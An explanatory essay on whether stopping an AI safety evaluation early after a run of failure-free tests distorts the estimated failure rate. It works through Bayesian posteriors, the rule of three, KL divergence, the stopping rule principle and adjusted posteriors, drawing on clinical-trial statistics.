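# Stopping an AI safety evaluation early on a good result: what it does to the risk estimate, and what KL divergence can show

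## The question, and the statistics needed to answer it

An AI safety evaluation is a set of tests that measures how often a model misbehaves, for instance by helping with a request it should refuse. A model may refuse a request four times and comply the fifth, so evaluators run many tests, count the failures and estimate a failure rate. Tests take time and money, so evaluators sometimes check the results before the planned end and stop if they look good enough. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether stopping this way distorts the estimate, mostly in the context of clinical trials, which researchers stop early for similar reasons.

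Suppose an evaluator plans to run 300 tests on one model. She checks the results after the first 100 and finds no failures, so she stops and reports that the model is low-risk. If she had found even one failure, she would have continued to 300.

She wants to know the failure rate θ, which is the probability that the model fails one test drawn from the test distribution, the pool of situations the tests are meant to represent. Her 100 tests without an observed failure are a clean run. Her check after test 100 is an interim look, because she examines the results before the planned end and may stop there. Her stopping rule is to stop at 100 tests if she has observed no failures, and otherwise to continue to 300.

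*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system may go into use, tabulates how many trials without a failure are needed to bound the failure rate at 95% confidence. A bound of 10% takes 29 trials, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. An evaluator who tolerates a failure rate of at most 1% would therefore plan about 300 tests.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers a tool called optstop for stopping evaluations early. The rationale is that extra trials reduce uncertainty quickly at first, but later add cost for little gain in precision. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that optstop ends a part of an evaluation once the range of plausible values for the model's performance is narrower than a width the user has chosen. A width of 0.05 means precision to within 2.5 percentage points either way. The evaluator in the example stops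 because the result is good, not because the estimate is precise enough.

### What a clean run leaves open

A run with no failures does not mean the failure rate is zero. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three responses. Three responses are too few to distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that sometimes does, because a prompt with a 20% failure rate would still produce no failures about half the time.

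*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a small example of failures that appeared late. The experiment ran the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, on a Qwen2.5 model with a basic safety prompt. After five responses to each prompt, four prompts had produced a failure. After 25 responses, six had, including two that had produced none in the first five.

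In the same experiment, 7,825 responses included 46 failures, all from those six prompts. Twenty-five responses to one prompt are therefore a poor substitute for 25 separate draws from the test distribution. The calculations below assume that each test is a separate draw, independent of the others, and that the grader recognises every failure.

### Version (a): any failure rate is possible

Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value of θ is before testing. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for each value of θ. If the model's failure rate is θ, it passes one test with probability 1 − θ and passes 100 independent tests with probability (1 − θ)^100. That comes to about 37% for a failure rate of 1%, and to 0.6% for a failure rate of 5%. Bayes' formula multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the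 product so that the probabilities add up to one:

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) ÷ (total of prior × likelihood over all values of θ)

The result is the posterior, the distribution of plausibility after testing.

Suppose the evaluator starts with a simple prior that treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. This uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), a member of the Beta family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, in which updating takes only addition. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the rule for trials with yes-or-no outcomes in *Is Repeated Bayesian Interim Analysis Consequence-Free?*. For an evaluation with k failures in n tests, the rule turns a Beta(α, β) prior into a Beta(α + k, β + n − k) posterior, whose mean is (α + k) ÷ (α + β + n). If the evaluator starts with the uniform prior and sees no failures in 100 tests, the posterior is Beta(1, 101),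 and its mean is 1/102, or about 0.98%.

The mean is positive even though no test failed, because the prior gave weight to every positive failure rate and 100 passes cannot rule out the small ones. One failure in the 100 tests would have given Beta(2, 100) and a mean of 1.96%.

A credible interval is a range that contains θ with a stated posterior probability. For a safety claim the upper end matters most, so it is natural to start the interval at zero and look for the value u that leaves 5% of the posterior above it. Under Beta(1, 101) the probability that θ exceeds u is (1 − u)^101. Setting that to 0.05 gives u = 2.9%. The evaluator can report a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 2.9%, provided she accepts the uniform prior. (An interval that leaves 2.5% on each side, the kind Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, runs from 0.025% to about 3.6%.)

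After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The exact limit is the failure rate u at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − u)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) ≈ −2.996. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is close to 3/n. The rule gives a limit of 3% for 100 tests and 1% for 300.

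The rule of three gives a confidence limit. This kind of limit describes how often the procedure would be wrong if repeated, and it needs no prior. The credible limit of 2.9% is a probability statement about this model's θ, so it depends on a prior. With a uniform prior and no observed failures, the two limits are nearly equal.

The rule is common in drug safety, where researchers use it to bound how frequent a side effect might be when no patient in a trial had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes a drawback: treating the limit as a frequency can make a side effect that nobody observed appear more common than it is. Srivastava similarly warns about clean trials that "a bound is not a measurement". The 3% is an upper bound on how often the model fails, not an estimate of it. *Systematic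 reviews of adverse effects* adds that a report of zero events should prompt questions about how thoroughly anyone looked and how many patients they followed. Much the same questions apply to an evaluator's clean run.

### Version (b): the model is either risky or safe

The uniform prior is convenient, but it makes a failure rate near 90% as plausible as one near 0.1%, which is an odd assumption about a model that its developer has already trained to refuse. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, suppose instead that the model is either risky, with θ = 1%, or safe, with θ = 0.01%, and that the evaluator considers the two equally likely before testing.

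| Kind of model | Failure rate θ | Prior | Probability of 100 clean tests | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 0.50 | 0.366 | 0.183 | 27% |
| Safe | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 73% |

The clean run lowers the probability of "risky" from 50% to 27%. This shift is modest for 100 tests because a risky model passes all 100 more than a third of the time.

Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, explain a posterior as a frequency in an imagined population, and the table can be read the same way. If 2,000 models, half of them risky and half safe, each went through 100 tests, about 366 of the risky models and 990 of the safe ones would produce a clean run. The posterior of 27% is the share of those 1,356 models that are risky. It is correct in this sense for a population with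 the prior's mix of models. If nine models in ten were risky, 27% would be far too low.

The two versions also give different estimates from identical data, because the prior still matters after 100 tests. The posterior mean failure rate is 0.98% in version (a) and 0.28% in version (b).

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

A shift from 50% to 27% is easy to describe because only two possibilities are in play. For distributions in general, statisticians often use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one whole distribution lies from another as a single number. For distributions P and Q over the same possibilities x,

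D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every x. For a continuous quantity an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

In version (b), let P be the posterior (27% risky, 73% safe) and Q the prior (50% each). There are two terms:

- risky: 0.27 × ln(0.27 ÷ 0.50) = 0.27 × (−0.616) = −0.166
- safe: 0.73 × ln(0.73 ÷ 0.50) = 0.73 × 0.378 = 0.276

They add up to 0.110 nats.

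*An information metric for comparing and assessing informative interim decisions* (Caruso, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2025) explains KL divergence through surprise. The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −ln p, so rarer outcomes have higher surprisal. If the true proportions of two outcomes are 27% and 73%, someone who believes those proportions has an average surprisal of 0.583 nats, while someone who still believes 50/50 averages 0.693. The difference of 0.110 nats is the KL divergence, which is the average extra surprisal from believing the wrong distribution.

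KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence in version (b) is 0.119 nats when measured from the prior to the posterior instead.

KL divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't show which way a belief moved. If the tests had gone badly and raised the probability of "risky" to 73%, the divergence from the prior would again have been 0.110 nats, even though that result would have been alarming and the actual one was reassuring. To learn the direction, one has to look at the distributions themselves.

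The divergence also depends heavily on the prior. In version (a), the same 100 clean tests give a divergence of 3.63 nats from the Beta(1, 101) posterior to the uniform prior, about 33 times the figure for version (b). The uniform prior spread its weight over failure rates up to 100%, and the clean tests made nearly all of that range implausible.

Both calculations compare a belief before testing with a belief after it. Caruso and colleagues instead use the formula to compare two posteriors from the same data. One posterior ignores the decision to stop, and the other takes it into account. They call the result the adaptation-induced posterior divergence, or AIPD.

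### What the disagreement is about

Everyone agrees that the evaluator learns less from 100 tests than she would from 300. If all 300 had passed, her upper bound in version (a) would have been 0.99% rather than 2.9%, and the probability of "risky" in version (b) would have been 4.8% rather than 27%. Suppose a colleague planned exactly 100 tests of the same model, ran them all and saw no failures. The disputed question is whether the two evaluators should report the same posterior, since they have the same data but one of them stopped because of what she saw.

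Kristensen and Parner discuss a medical trial with the same structure. Investigator A collects 2n observations whatever happens. Investigator B will stop after the first n if their average exceeds a threshold, and otherwise collect n more. The average stays below the threshold, so B carries on, and both finish with the same 2n observations. The puzzle is whether B's unused option to stop should change what B infers about the treatment.

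Medical researchers have had to face such questions because their trials can stop early. In a group-sequential trial, they analyse the data at several planned points and may stop for efficacy, when the treatment already looks clearly better, or for futility, when the trial is unlikely to show a benefit. Stopping early saves money and spares patients the inferior treatment. In these trials, θ is the treatment effect. A good interim result is high in a trial but low in a safety evaluation, so overstating a drug's benefit corresponds to understating a model's failure rate.

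Statisticians broadly agree that significance tests must be corrected for repeated looks at the data, usually with stricter thresholds, because each additional look gives a useless treatment another chance to appear effective. They disagree about Bayesian posteriors. In *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) write that "confusion persists" about whether repeated looks affect Bayesian designs at all.

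There are roughly three views on whether an analysis should account for the stopping rule. The biostatisticians Donald Berry and Frank Harrell hold that the rule is irrelevant to the posterior, which depends only on the prior, the likelihood and the observed data. Caruso and colleagues hold that the decision to stop is itself informative and that the analysis should be conditional on it. Liu and colleagues hold that much depends on the prior, particularly on whether the analyst's prior matches the real spread of θ across the population of trials.

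## First position: the stopping rule does not change the posterior

Berry and Harrell argue that the evaluator who stopped after 100 clean tests and the colleague who had planned exactly 100 should report the same posterior. This view rests on a short proof that holds whenever the decision to stop depended only on the reported results.

### Why the stopping rule cancels

Let x be the complete record of results up to the moment testing ended. For an evaluation to end with x, the tests have to produce those results, which happens with probability P(x | θ). The evaluator also has to continue at every earlier look and stop at the last one. Call the probability of those choices, given the results, s(x). If she decides by looking at the record and nothing else, s(x) may vary with x but contains no θ. The full likelihood is P(x | θ) × s(x), and Bayes' formula gives

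posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × P(x | θ) × s(x) ÷ (total of prior × P(x | θ) × s(x) over all values of θ)

Since s(x) is the same for every value of θ, it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, leaving the unadjusted posterior.

In the running example, s(x) is 1 for both people, because the evaluator's rule was to stop after 100 clean tests and her colleague's plan was to stop after 100 tests whatever the results. With the uniform prior, both therefore get the posterior Beta(1, 101). If the evaluator had tossed a coin to decide whether to stop, s(x) would have been one half and would still have cancelled.

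Even with this proof, an early stop can be evidence about the model. In version (b), she is far more likely to stop at test 100 if the model is safe than if it is risky. Someone who heard only that she had stopped there would learn a good deal, because he could infer that she saw no failures. If he already had the test record, he would learn nothing more from the stop, because he could have predicted it from the record and the rule.

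### One failure in 100 tests, under two plans

Suppose two evaluators each see 99 passes and then a failure on test 100. One had planned to run 100 tests, and the other had planned to stop at the first failure. Under the fixed plan, the probability of one failure in 100 tests is 100 × θ(1 − θ)^99, because the failure could have come at any of 100 positions. Under the plan to stop at the first failure, the probability of stopping at test 100 is θ(1 − θ)^99. The factor of 100 doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized. With a uniform prior, both evaluators get the posterior Beta(2, 100).

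Significance tests give the two evaluators different results. To test the hypothesis that the failure rate is 5%, each evaluator computes the probability that a model with that rate would do at least as well as this one did. Under the fixed plan, that means at most one failure in 100 tests, which has probability 3.7%. Under the other plan, it means no failure in the first 99 tests, which has probability 0.6%. The same 100 results therefore count as moderate evidence against a 5% failure rate in one report and strong evidence in the other.

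Unbiased estimates, which are right on average over repetitions of the same plan, also depend on the plan. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the record of a discussion among statisticians, Bartlett points out that if six of 100 trials succeed, the unbiased estimate of the success rate is 6/100 if the number of trials was fixed, but 5/99 if the experimenter was waiting for the sixth success. By the same formula, if an evaluator tests a model until it fails once, and that happens on test 100, the unbiased estimate of the failure rate is 0/99, or zero, even though the model has just failed.

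Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, add that which plan has a "fixed" sample size depends on how the unit of observation is defined. If the unit is a single test, a plan to run 100 tests has a fixed sample size. If the unit is the interval up to the next failure, the plan with a fixed sample size is instead the one that stops at the first failure, because it always observes exactly one interval.

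### From Barnard to the stopping rule principle

The British statistician George Barnard first suggested in 1947 that stopping rules were irrelevant. Leonard Savage recalled in the 1962 discussion that Barnard originally argued that the design of a sequential experiment is whatever the experimenter intended to do, which people judging the results cannot know. When Savage first heard from Barnard in 1952 that stopping rules were irrelevant, he thought the idea "patently wrong". By 1962 he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it, although he never liked the argument from intentions.

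Barnard had by then narrowed the claim. He still held that the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but he thought it relevant when checking whether data agreed with a single hypothesis, with no alternatives specified. An evaluator estimating θ is choosing among fully specified hypotheses, because each possible failure rate gives the data a definite probability. If she began to doubt that her tests were independent and had no other model to use, she would be closer to checking a single hypothesis.

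In 1963 Edwards, Lindman and Savage stated the principle that data of any kind should be interpreted as if the experimenter had planned that sample size from the start, even if the experimenter kept collecting data until meeting a criterion that was sure to be met eventually. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes their statement. Lindley had made a similar claim about Bayesian significance tests in 1957, which Rouder (2014) cites, but Lindley limited it to "a wide class" of stopping rules.

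*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) gives the fullest defence of this position. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence an experiment provides about θ is in the likelihood function, so two results whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor are equivalent. From this, Berger and Wolpert derive the stopping rule principle, which is that the reason for stopping should not affect conclusions about θ. Their general version covers dependent observations and stopping rules that involve chance.

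They also describe an honest scientist who has to account for the stopping rule. The scientist has 100 observations whose average is two standard errors from zero, which is ordinarily significant at the 5% level, but tells a statistician that the plan was to collect another 100 if the result was not significant. Testing the data twice raises the threshold to 2.18 standard errors, so the result no longer counts and the scientist must collect the second batch. If the average of all 200 is 2.1 standard errors from zero, it fails, although it would have passed had nobody looked halfway. If it is 2.2, the statistician asks about further plans. The scientist would have continued if a grant were renewed, so the result is now significant only if the funder refuses the grant.

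Their second argument is harder to answer. Suppose an evaluator tosses a coin to choose between the fixed plan and the early-stopping plan, and both plans can produce the same record. If she reports one estimate for that record after heads and a different one after tails, always reporting the average of the two would give a smaller expected squared error whatever the true θ, because the toss gives no information about the model. Anyone who lets the stopping rule change the estimate could improve it in this way.

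Donald Berry brought the principle into medicine in the 1980s. According to *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (Zhou and Ji, 2021), he held that a trial's stopping thresholds need not depend on how many interim analyses the researchers plan. In his view, researchers may stop at any analysis where the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds, say, 95%.

### Harrell's simulation

Harrell tested whether such probabilities can be trusted when a trial stops. He simulated 50,000 trials, each with a treatment effect drawn from a prior centred on zero that favoured small effects. Each trial could enrol up to 500 patients, and he recomputed the posterior after each patient. A trial stopped for efficacy once the probability of a positive effect reached 95%, and for futility once the probability that the effect was below 0.05, the smallest worthwhile benefit, reached 90%.

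| How the trial ended | Number of trials | Average posterior probability at stopping | Share for which the conclusion was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (effect above zero) | 20,393 | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Futility (effect below 0.05) | 28,438 | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Ran to 500 patients | 1,169 | varied | close to the stated probability |

The probabilities matched the truth with up to 500 looks at the data and no correction for repeated looks. In trials that stopped for efficacy, the plain average of the patients' results overestimated the effect, but the posterior mean did not, because the prior pulled it towards zero by the right amount.

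Counting across the population of 2,000 models from version (b) gives the same result. If the evaluator applies her rule to all of them, she stops at test 100 on those with no failures, and 27% of these are risky, which equals the posterior probability. Running 200 more tests on the other models doesn't change that 27%. The models she stopped on have an observed failure rate of zero, but their true average failure rate is 0.28%, which is also the posterior mean.

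The stopping rule biases the observed share of failures, but not the posterior. For a model with a true failure rate of 1%, the observed share averages 0.76% under her rule, because she stops with a share of zero whenever the first 100 tests produce no failures. The cancellation proof does not correct this bias for an evaluator who reports the observed share.

Harrell's match depends on the effects in the simulated trials coming from the same prior he used in the analysis. The proof shows how to update a prior but cannot show that the prior is right. Liu and colleagues direct their criticism at this limitation.

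### When a stopping rule is informative

Defenders of the first position do adjust for some stopping rules. Raiffa and Schlaifer split the likelihood, as above, into a data part and a stopping part, and give two conditions under which the stopping part drops out. First, the probability of stopping, given the recorded data, must not depend on θ. Second, if that probability depends on another unknown quantity, such as the available money, that quantity must be independent of θ in the prior. They call a stopping process that meets both conditions noninformative.

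In their example of an informative stopping rule, an operator knows the true θ and ends the process after 10 observations if θ is at most one half, and after 20 if it is higher. An onlooker who sees the process end at 10 knows that θ is at most one half, whatever the results were. Here s(x) depends on θ, so it doesn't cancel. The same would be true if an evaluator stopped because of something she knew about the model but left out of her report.

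*Informative stopping rules*, a section of a Bayesian textbook, gives a less artificial example, due to Roberts in 1967. Researchers want to know how many fish live in a lake. They tag and release a known number, then later catch a sample and count the tags. If each fish has the same unknown chance of being caught, a lake with more fish tends to yield a bigger catch, so the sample size gives information about the population beyond the proportion of tagged fish. If the chance of capture were known to be about 10%, a catch of 60 would suggest a population of roughly 600, even before anyone counted the tags.

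Advocates of adjustment cite Berger and Wolpert's discussion of informative stopping, which begins on page 88 and includes an example in which ignoring the stopping rule would be a serious mistake. Observations arrive about once a second if θ is 0.49 and about once an hour if θ is 0.51, and the experimenter stops at the first observation after one minute. If there are 60 observations, it matters enormously whether the experiment took one minute or two and a half days. Berger and Wolpert's remedy is to record the arrival times as part of the data. Stopping then depends only on the recorded data, and the ordinary likelihood already contains all the information the timing gives about θ.

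Berger and Wolpert call a stopping rule informative only if it adds information about θ that the recorded data lack, and they expect such rules to be rare in practice. They reject the common definition, under which a rule is informative if the final sample size provides information about θ, because sample size very often does. Their argument therefore gives little support to adjusting for an evaluator's decision to stop on a clean run that she reports in full. Informative rules may be less rare in AI testing than they expected, since developers often know things about their models that never enter the evaluator's data.

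### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The most familiar objection to the first position is that it lets a determined experimenter keep sampling until the desired conclusion appears. Peter Armitage raised it in the 1962 discussion, saying that if someone deliberately stopped once the results were far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Significance tests can be abused this way, since repeated testing will eventually produce any level of significance, and Armitage asked whether the same was true of posteriors.

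Savage argued that an experimenter can't guarantee misleading evidence by choosing when to stop. Suppose hypothesis A is true, and an experimenter who wants people to believe B keeps sampling until the data are k times as probable under B as under A. The chance that the experimenter ever reaches that ratio is at most 1/k.

The proof starts from the records at which the experimenter could stop and claim success. For each one, P(record | A) is by definition at most P(record | B) ÷ k. The records are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities under B sum to at most 1. Their probabilities under A therefore sum to at most 1/k, and this sum is the chance of success when A is true.

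Savage illustrated this with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. An experimenter draws with replacement, hoping to show that the urn is mostly red. Each red ball multiplies the evidence ratio by three and each black ball divides it by three, so a ratio of at least 10 requires at least three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the probability that the experimenter never reaches that ratio, however long the drawing continues, is 26/27.

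The bound works the same way in version (b). An evaluator determined to clear a risky model might keep testing until the likelihood ratio reaches ten to one in favour of "safe". Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.9999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.01, so she would reach her target if the first 232 tests were all passes. For a risky model, the chance of that is 9.7%. Each failure divides the ratio by 100, and it takes another 463 passes to offset it. Her chance of ever succeeding stays below 10% however long she continues, so nearly all of it comes from that first unbroken run.

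Zhou and Ji report Berry's reply to the same charge, which is that a posterior probability is not expected to rise or fall as data come in. If the probability of a benefit is now 94%, its expected value after the next patient is also 94%. More data may move it past 95% or further away, but nobody can guarantee which. With normally distributed outcomes, the expected number of further patients needed to raise it by any fixed amount is infinite.

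However, when the true hypothesis covers a range of values, such as "the drug has no benefit", the bound applies only to an average over that range, weighted by the prior. Savage conceded that an experimenter can almost surely convince someone that a very slightly negative effect is positive. He argued in defence that a person with a broad prior had been very sure beforehand that the effect was not so close to zero. An evaluator faces the same difficulty with a model whose failure rate is barely above the tolerated limit.

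The prior must also be a probability distribution. A flat prior over all real numbers is "improper", meaning that its total is infinite, so the step in the proof that caps the sum at 1 fails. Berger and Wolpert work through an example in which an experimenter samples from a normal distribution and stops as soon as the average is more than, say, two standard errors from zero, which is certain to happen eventually. The 95% interval from a flat prior then never contains zero, even when the true mean is zero. A similar failure can occur with probabilities that are only finitely additive, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes need not add up to the probability of the whole. The proof needs them to add up because the experimenter has infinitely many possible stopping points. The uniform prior on failure rates from 0 to 100% is proper, so neither exception affects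 the evaluator's Beta(1, 101).

Berger and Wolpert suggest that someone who suspects such a scheme should reconsider the prior. An experimenter who tries so hard to exclude zero may have reason to think zero is the true value, so zero deserves its own prior probability. Suppose zero gets a probability of one half, and the other half is spread over a normal distribution with variance 10. If the experimenter stops after 10,000 observations with an average three standard errors from zero, their formula still gives zero a posterior probability of about 78%.

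### Mayo's objection

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks these replies miss what is wrong with trying again and again. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (2025; QRPs are questionable research practices), she argues that the relevant error rate is the probability of getting a nominally significant result at any of the looks taken. That probability grows with each look, and a report that omits it misstates how well the test has probed the claim. She also rejects Barnard's original argument, pointing out in *George Barnard’s birthday* (2017) that a preregistered plan records the stopping rule, so critics can ask about it without guessing at anyone's private intentions.

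The second point seems right, and the first position is better without the argument from intentions. The cancellation proof works just as well when everyone knows the stopping rule.

Zhou and Ji give figures that support her main objection. They consider trials of a drug with exactly zero effect, with up to 1,000 patients, a standard normal prior and a rule to stop once the probability of a benefit exceeds 95%. The share of trials that wrongly end in success is 5% with one analysis, 17% with ten and 39% with 1,000. Yet by the 1/k bound, under the same prior and threshold, at most one in 19 of all drugs without a benefit would ever reach 95%, however often anyone looked. The two results are compatible because most drugs without a benefit are clearly harmful under this prior, and those rarely look good for long. Drugs with exactly zero effect are the most likely of this group to be wrongly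 declared successful. In Harrell's simulation, which used a different prior, about 800 of roughly 25,000 trials without a benefit (3%) stopped for efficacy.

Berger and Wolpert reply that an experimenter who exploits the stopping rule "misleads" people only by the frequentist standard, which holds θ fixed and imagines repeating the experiment. A Bayesian instead takes the data as given and asks which values of θ are plausible. Berger and Wolpert admit that this reply is unlikely to satisfy anyone with strong frequentist intuitions, and a safety regulator might reasonably share some of those intuitions. If developers can choose which models to submit and how long to keep testing, models just above the limit may be far more common than the prior assumes, and Mayo's error rate describes what happens to those models.

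The likelihood principle allows the regulator to ask for that rate. Berger and Wolpert accept that anyone choosing between designs must consider their stopping rules, and Zhou and Ji go further and argue that the principle gives little guidance on how well a decision procedure performs overall. A regulator could insist on a rule that rarely clears models just above the limit and still calculate the posterior from the final record without adjustment.

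## Second position: the analysis must take account of the decision to stop

Caruso and colleagues would object to the regulator's unadjusted posterior. They argue that when a trial stops early on a good result, a posterior that ignores the decision to stop is "artificially optimistic". They compare the stopping rule to a filter that lets through only strong early results, which on average make the treatment look better than it is. Harrell's simulation showed this bias in the plain averages of patients' results, but not in his posterior means.

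Flournoy and Tarima developed the recommended adjustment in 2023 for two-stage trials. Caruso and colleagues, including Flournoy, extend it to any number of stages.

### Splitting the likelihood

An adaptive experiment is one whose course depends on its earlier results. *A General Framework for the Analysis of Adaptive Experiments* (Marschner, 2021) divides the information in such an experiment into two parts, one from the outcomes and one from the course the experiment took.

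Let x be the complete record of results, as before, and let d be the sequence of decisions to continue or stop. The record and the rule together determine the decisions, so the probability of x is the same as the probability of x and d together. The definition of conditional probability then gives

P(x | θ) = P(d | θ) × P(x | d, θ)

The first factor is the design likelihood, the probability for each θ of the decisions that occurred. The second is the likelihood of the data given those decisions. In a trial with several looks, the design likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the decision made at each look, given that the trial reached that look. A trial must stop at its planned end, so stopping there adds no factor.

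The factor s(x) in the cancellation proof was the probability of stopping given the actual record, so it did not contain θ. P(d | θ) is the probability of stopping given only θ, before the record is known. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the records that would have led to the same decisions, including those that never occurred, and it depends on θ.

Suppose the evaluator had used a slightly looser rule, stopping at 100 tests if there had been at most one failure, and had again seen none. In version (b), where the model is either risky or safe, the two factors are as follows.

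| | Risky (θ = 1%) | Safe (θ = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping at test 100 | 73.6% | 99.995% |
| Chance of no failures, given that she stopped | 49.7% | 99.0% |
| Product: chance of 100 clean tests | 36.6% | 99.0% |

The adjusted posterior combines the prior with the second row only. Equivalently, it divides the unadjusted posterior by the design likelihood and rescales the result:

adjusted posterior(θ) = unadjusted posterior(θ) ÷ [B × P(d | θ)]

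B is the average of 1 ÷ P(d | θ) over the unadjusted posterior, which makes the adjusted probabilities sum to one. With equal prior probabilities, the adjusted probability that the model is risky is 33%, compared with 27% unadjusted. The adjusted figure is higher because the formula compensates for the fact that a risky model was less likely to reach the stop.

Caruso and colleagues point out that B is also the Bayes factor between the conditional and the unconditional model, meaning the ratio of the probabilities that the two give to the data. Since B is never below 1, they conclude that the conditional model fits better. This argument seems weak, because B is at least 1 for every possible data set. The conditional model takes the decision as given and has to predict only the rest of the data, so a B of at least 1 is not evidence that it fits better.

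### A trial in three stages

Caruso and colleagues illustrate the adjustment with a trial of one treatment. Each patient's response is normally distributed around the true effect θ with a standard deviation of 1. Twelve patients enter at each stage, for a maximum of 36. The trial stops for efficacy if the average response so far is above 0.85 at the first look or 0.43 at the second, and for futility if it is below −0.85 at the first or −0.43 at the second. At the final analysis, an average above 0.28 counts as success, below −0.28 as failure, and in between as indeterminate.

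These are O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, which require a much stronger result to stop early than to stop late. They limit to 5% the chance of declaring a useless treatment effective, and give a treatment with a true effect of 0.5 a 90% chance of being declared effective. The prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.67. That is ten times the standard error of an average over 36 patients, so the prior has little influence on the unadjusted posterior.

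Suppose the first 12 patients average 1.00 and the trial stops. The unadjusted posterior is centred on 0.97. The adjusted posterior is proportional to the unadjusted one divided by the chance that a treatment with effect θ would have produced an average above 0.85 at the first look. The table shows how this adjustment changes the plausibility of four values of θ relative to θ = 1.

| True effect θ | Chance of stopping for efficacy at the first look | Unadjusted plausibility | Adjusted plausibility |
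|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.003 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.26 | 1.58 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Before the adjustment, a treatment with no effect is about 340 times less plausible than one with an effect of 1. Afterwards, no effect is somewhat more plausible than an effect of 1. The adjusted posterior is also much wider, since values from zero to one now have similar weight.

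The size of the change depends on how far the result is above the boundary. On the rare occasions when a useless treatment stopped the trial, it would usually only just exceed 0.85, and its average response in those trials would be about 0.93. More than half of those trials would show an average of at least 0.9. Once the stop is taken as given, an observed average of 0.9 barely distinguishes useless treatments from good ones, so the adjusted posterior is nearly flat over a wide range.

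When the observed average is 2, by contrast, we can rule out a useless treatment even after the adjustment, because only about one in a billion of the useless treatments that stopped the trial would show so large an average. At the values of θ that remain plausible, roughly 1.4 to 2.5, the trial would almost always have stopped. Their design likelihoods are between 0.97 and 1, so dividing by them changes almost nothing.

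The adjustment can also make a treatment look better, because the design likelihood includes decisions to continue. A trial is most likely to continue when θ is near zero. If the trial runs to the end and the final average is 0.30, the estimated effect rises when we divide the likelihood by the chance of continuing twice.

Caruso and colleagues call all these decisions informative, meaning that the investigators made them at planned looks using data on the main outcome. Nearly every group-sequential trial has an informative stopping rule by that definition, but this trial does not have one by Berger and Wolpert's, because its rule adds nothing to the recorded results. Caruso and colleagues mention one case that might satisfy both definitions, in which a trial of an eye treatment stops because patients' vision is deteriorating. The deterioration is closely related to the outcome under study,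 so if the report left it out, Berger and Wolpert would also want an adjustment.

### The evidence that the adjustment leaves out

The main objection is that the unadjusted posterior already takes account of the decision to stop, because the data and the stopping rule determine that decision. Kristensen and Parner prove a more general result, that the likelihood under what they call a well-behaved design is proportional to that of a fixed design. Among other conditions, each outcome in a well-behaved design depends on θ and the current design choice but not on earlier results.

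The factorisation itself shows where the decision goes. Suppose someone hears about the evaluator's decision first and about the results later. There are two updates:

1. prior(θ) × P(d | θ) gives the posterior after hearing of the decision.
2. That posterior × P(x | d, θ) gives prior(θ) × P(x | θ), which is the unadjusted posterior once rescaled.

In the example with the looser rule, the probability that the model is risky starts at 50%. Learning that the evaluator stopped at test 100 lowers it to 42%, and then learning that she saw no failures lowers it to 27%. The adjusted posterior applies only the second update to the prior, which gives 33%.

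Caruso and colleagues say that the adjusted posterior treats stopping decisions "as part of the data", but the formula removes the evidence those decisions give about θ. The word "condition" may have caused the confusion. Conditioning the joint distribution of θ and the data on the stop changes beliefs about θ as well as expectations about the data. The adjusted posterior conditions only the distribution of the data for each θ and leaves the prior unchanged.

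Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, describe the same formula more accurately. They study selection in general, where an analyst draws conclusions about a parameter θ only if the data look interesting. They say the adjusted posterior removes the information that the selection itself carries about θ, and they consider this an advantage because the remaining information cannot contain selection bias.

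The amount of evidence lost depends on the case. If the average in the three-stage trial is 0.9, the part of the likelihood that the adjustment keeps is highest at θ ≈ −0.7, which would mean the treatment is harmful. Such a treatment had about a one in 25 million chance of stopping the trial for efficacy at the first look. The adjusted posterior leaves out this low probability, so only the prior pulls the estimate away from such values.

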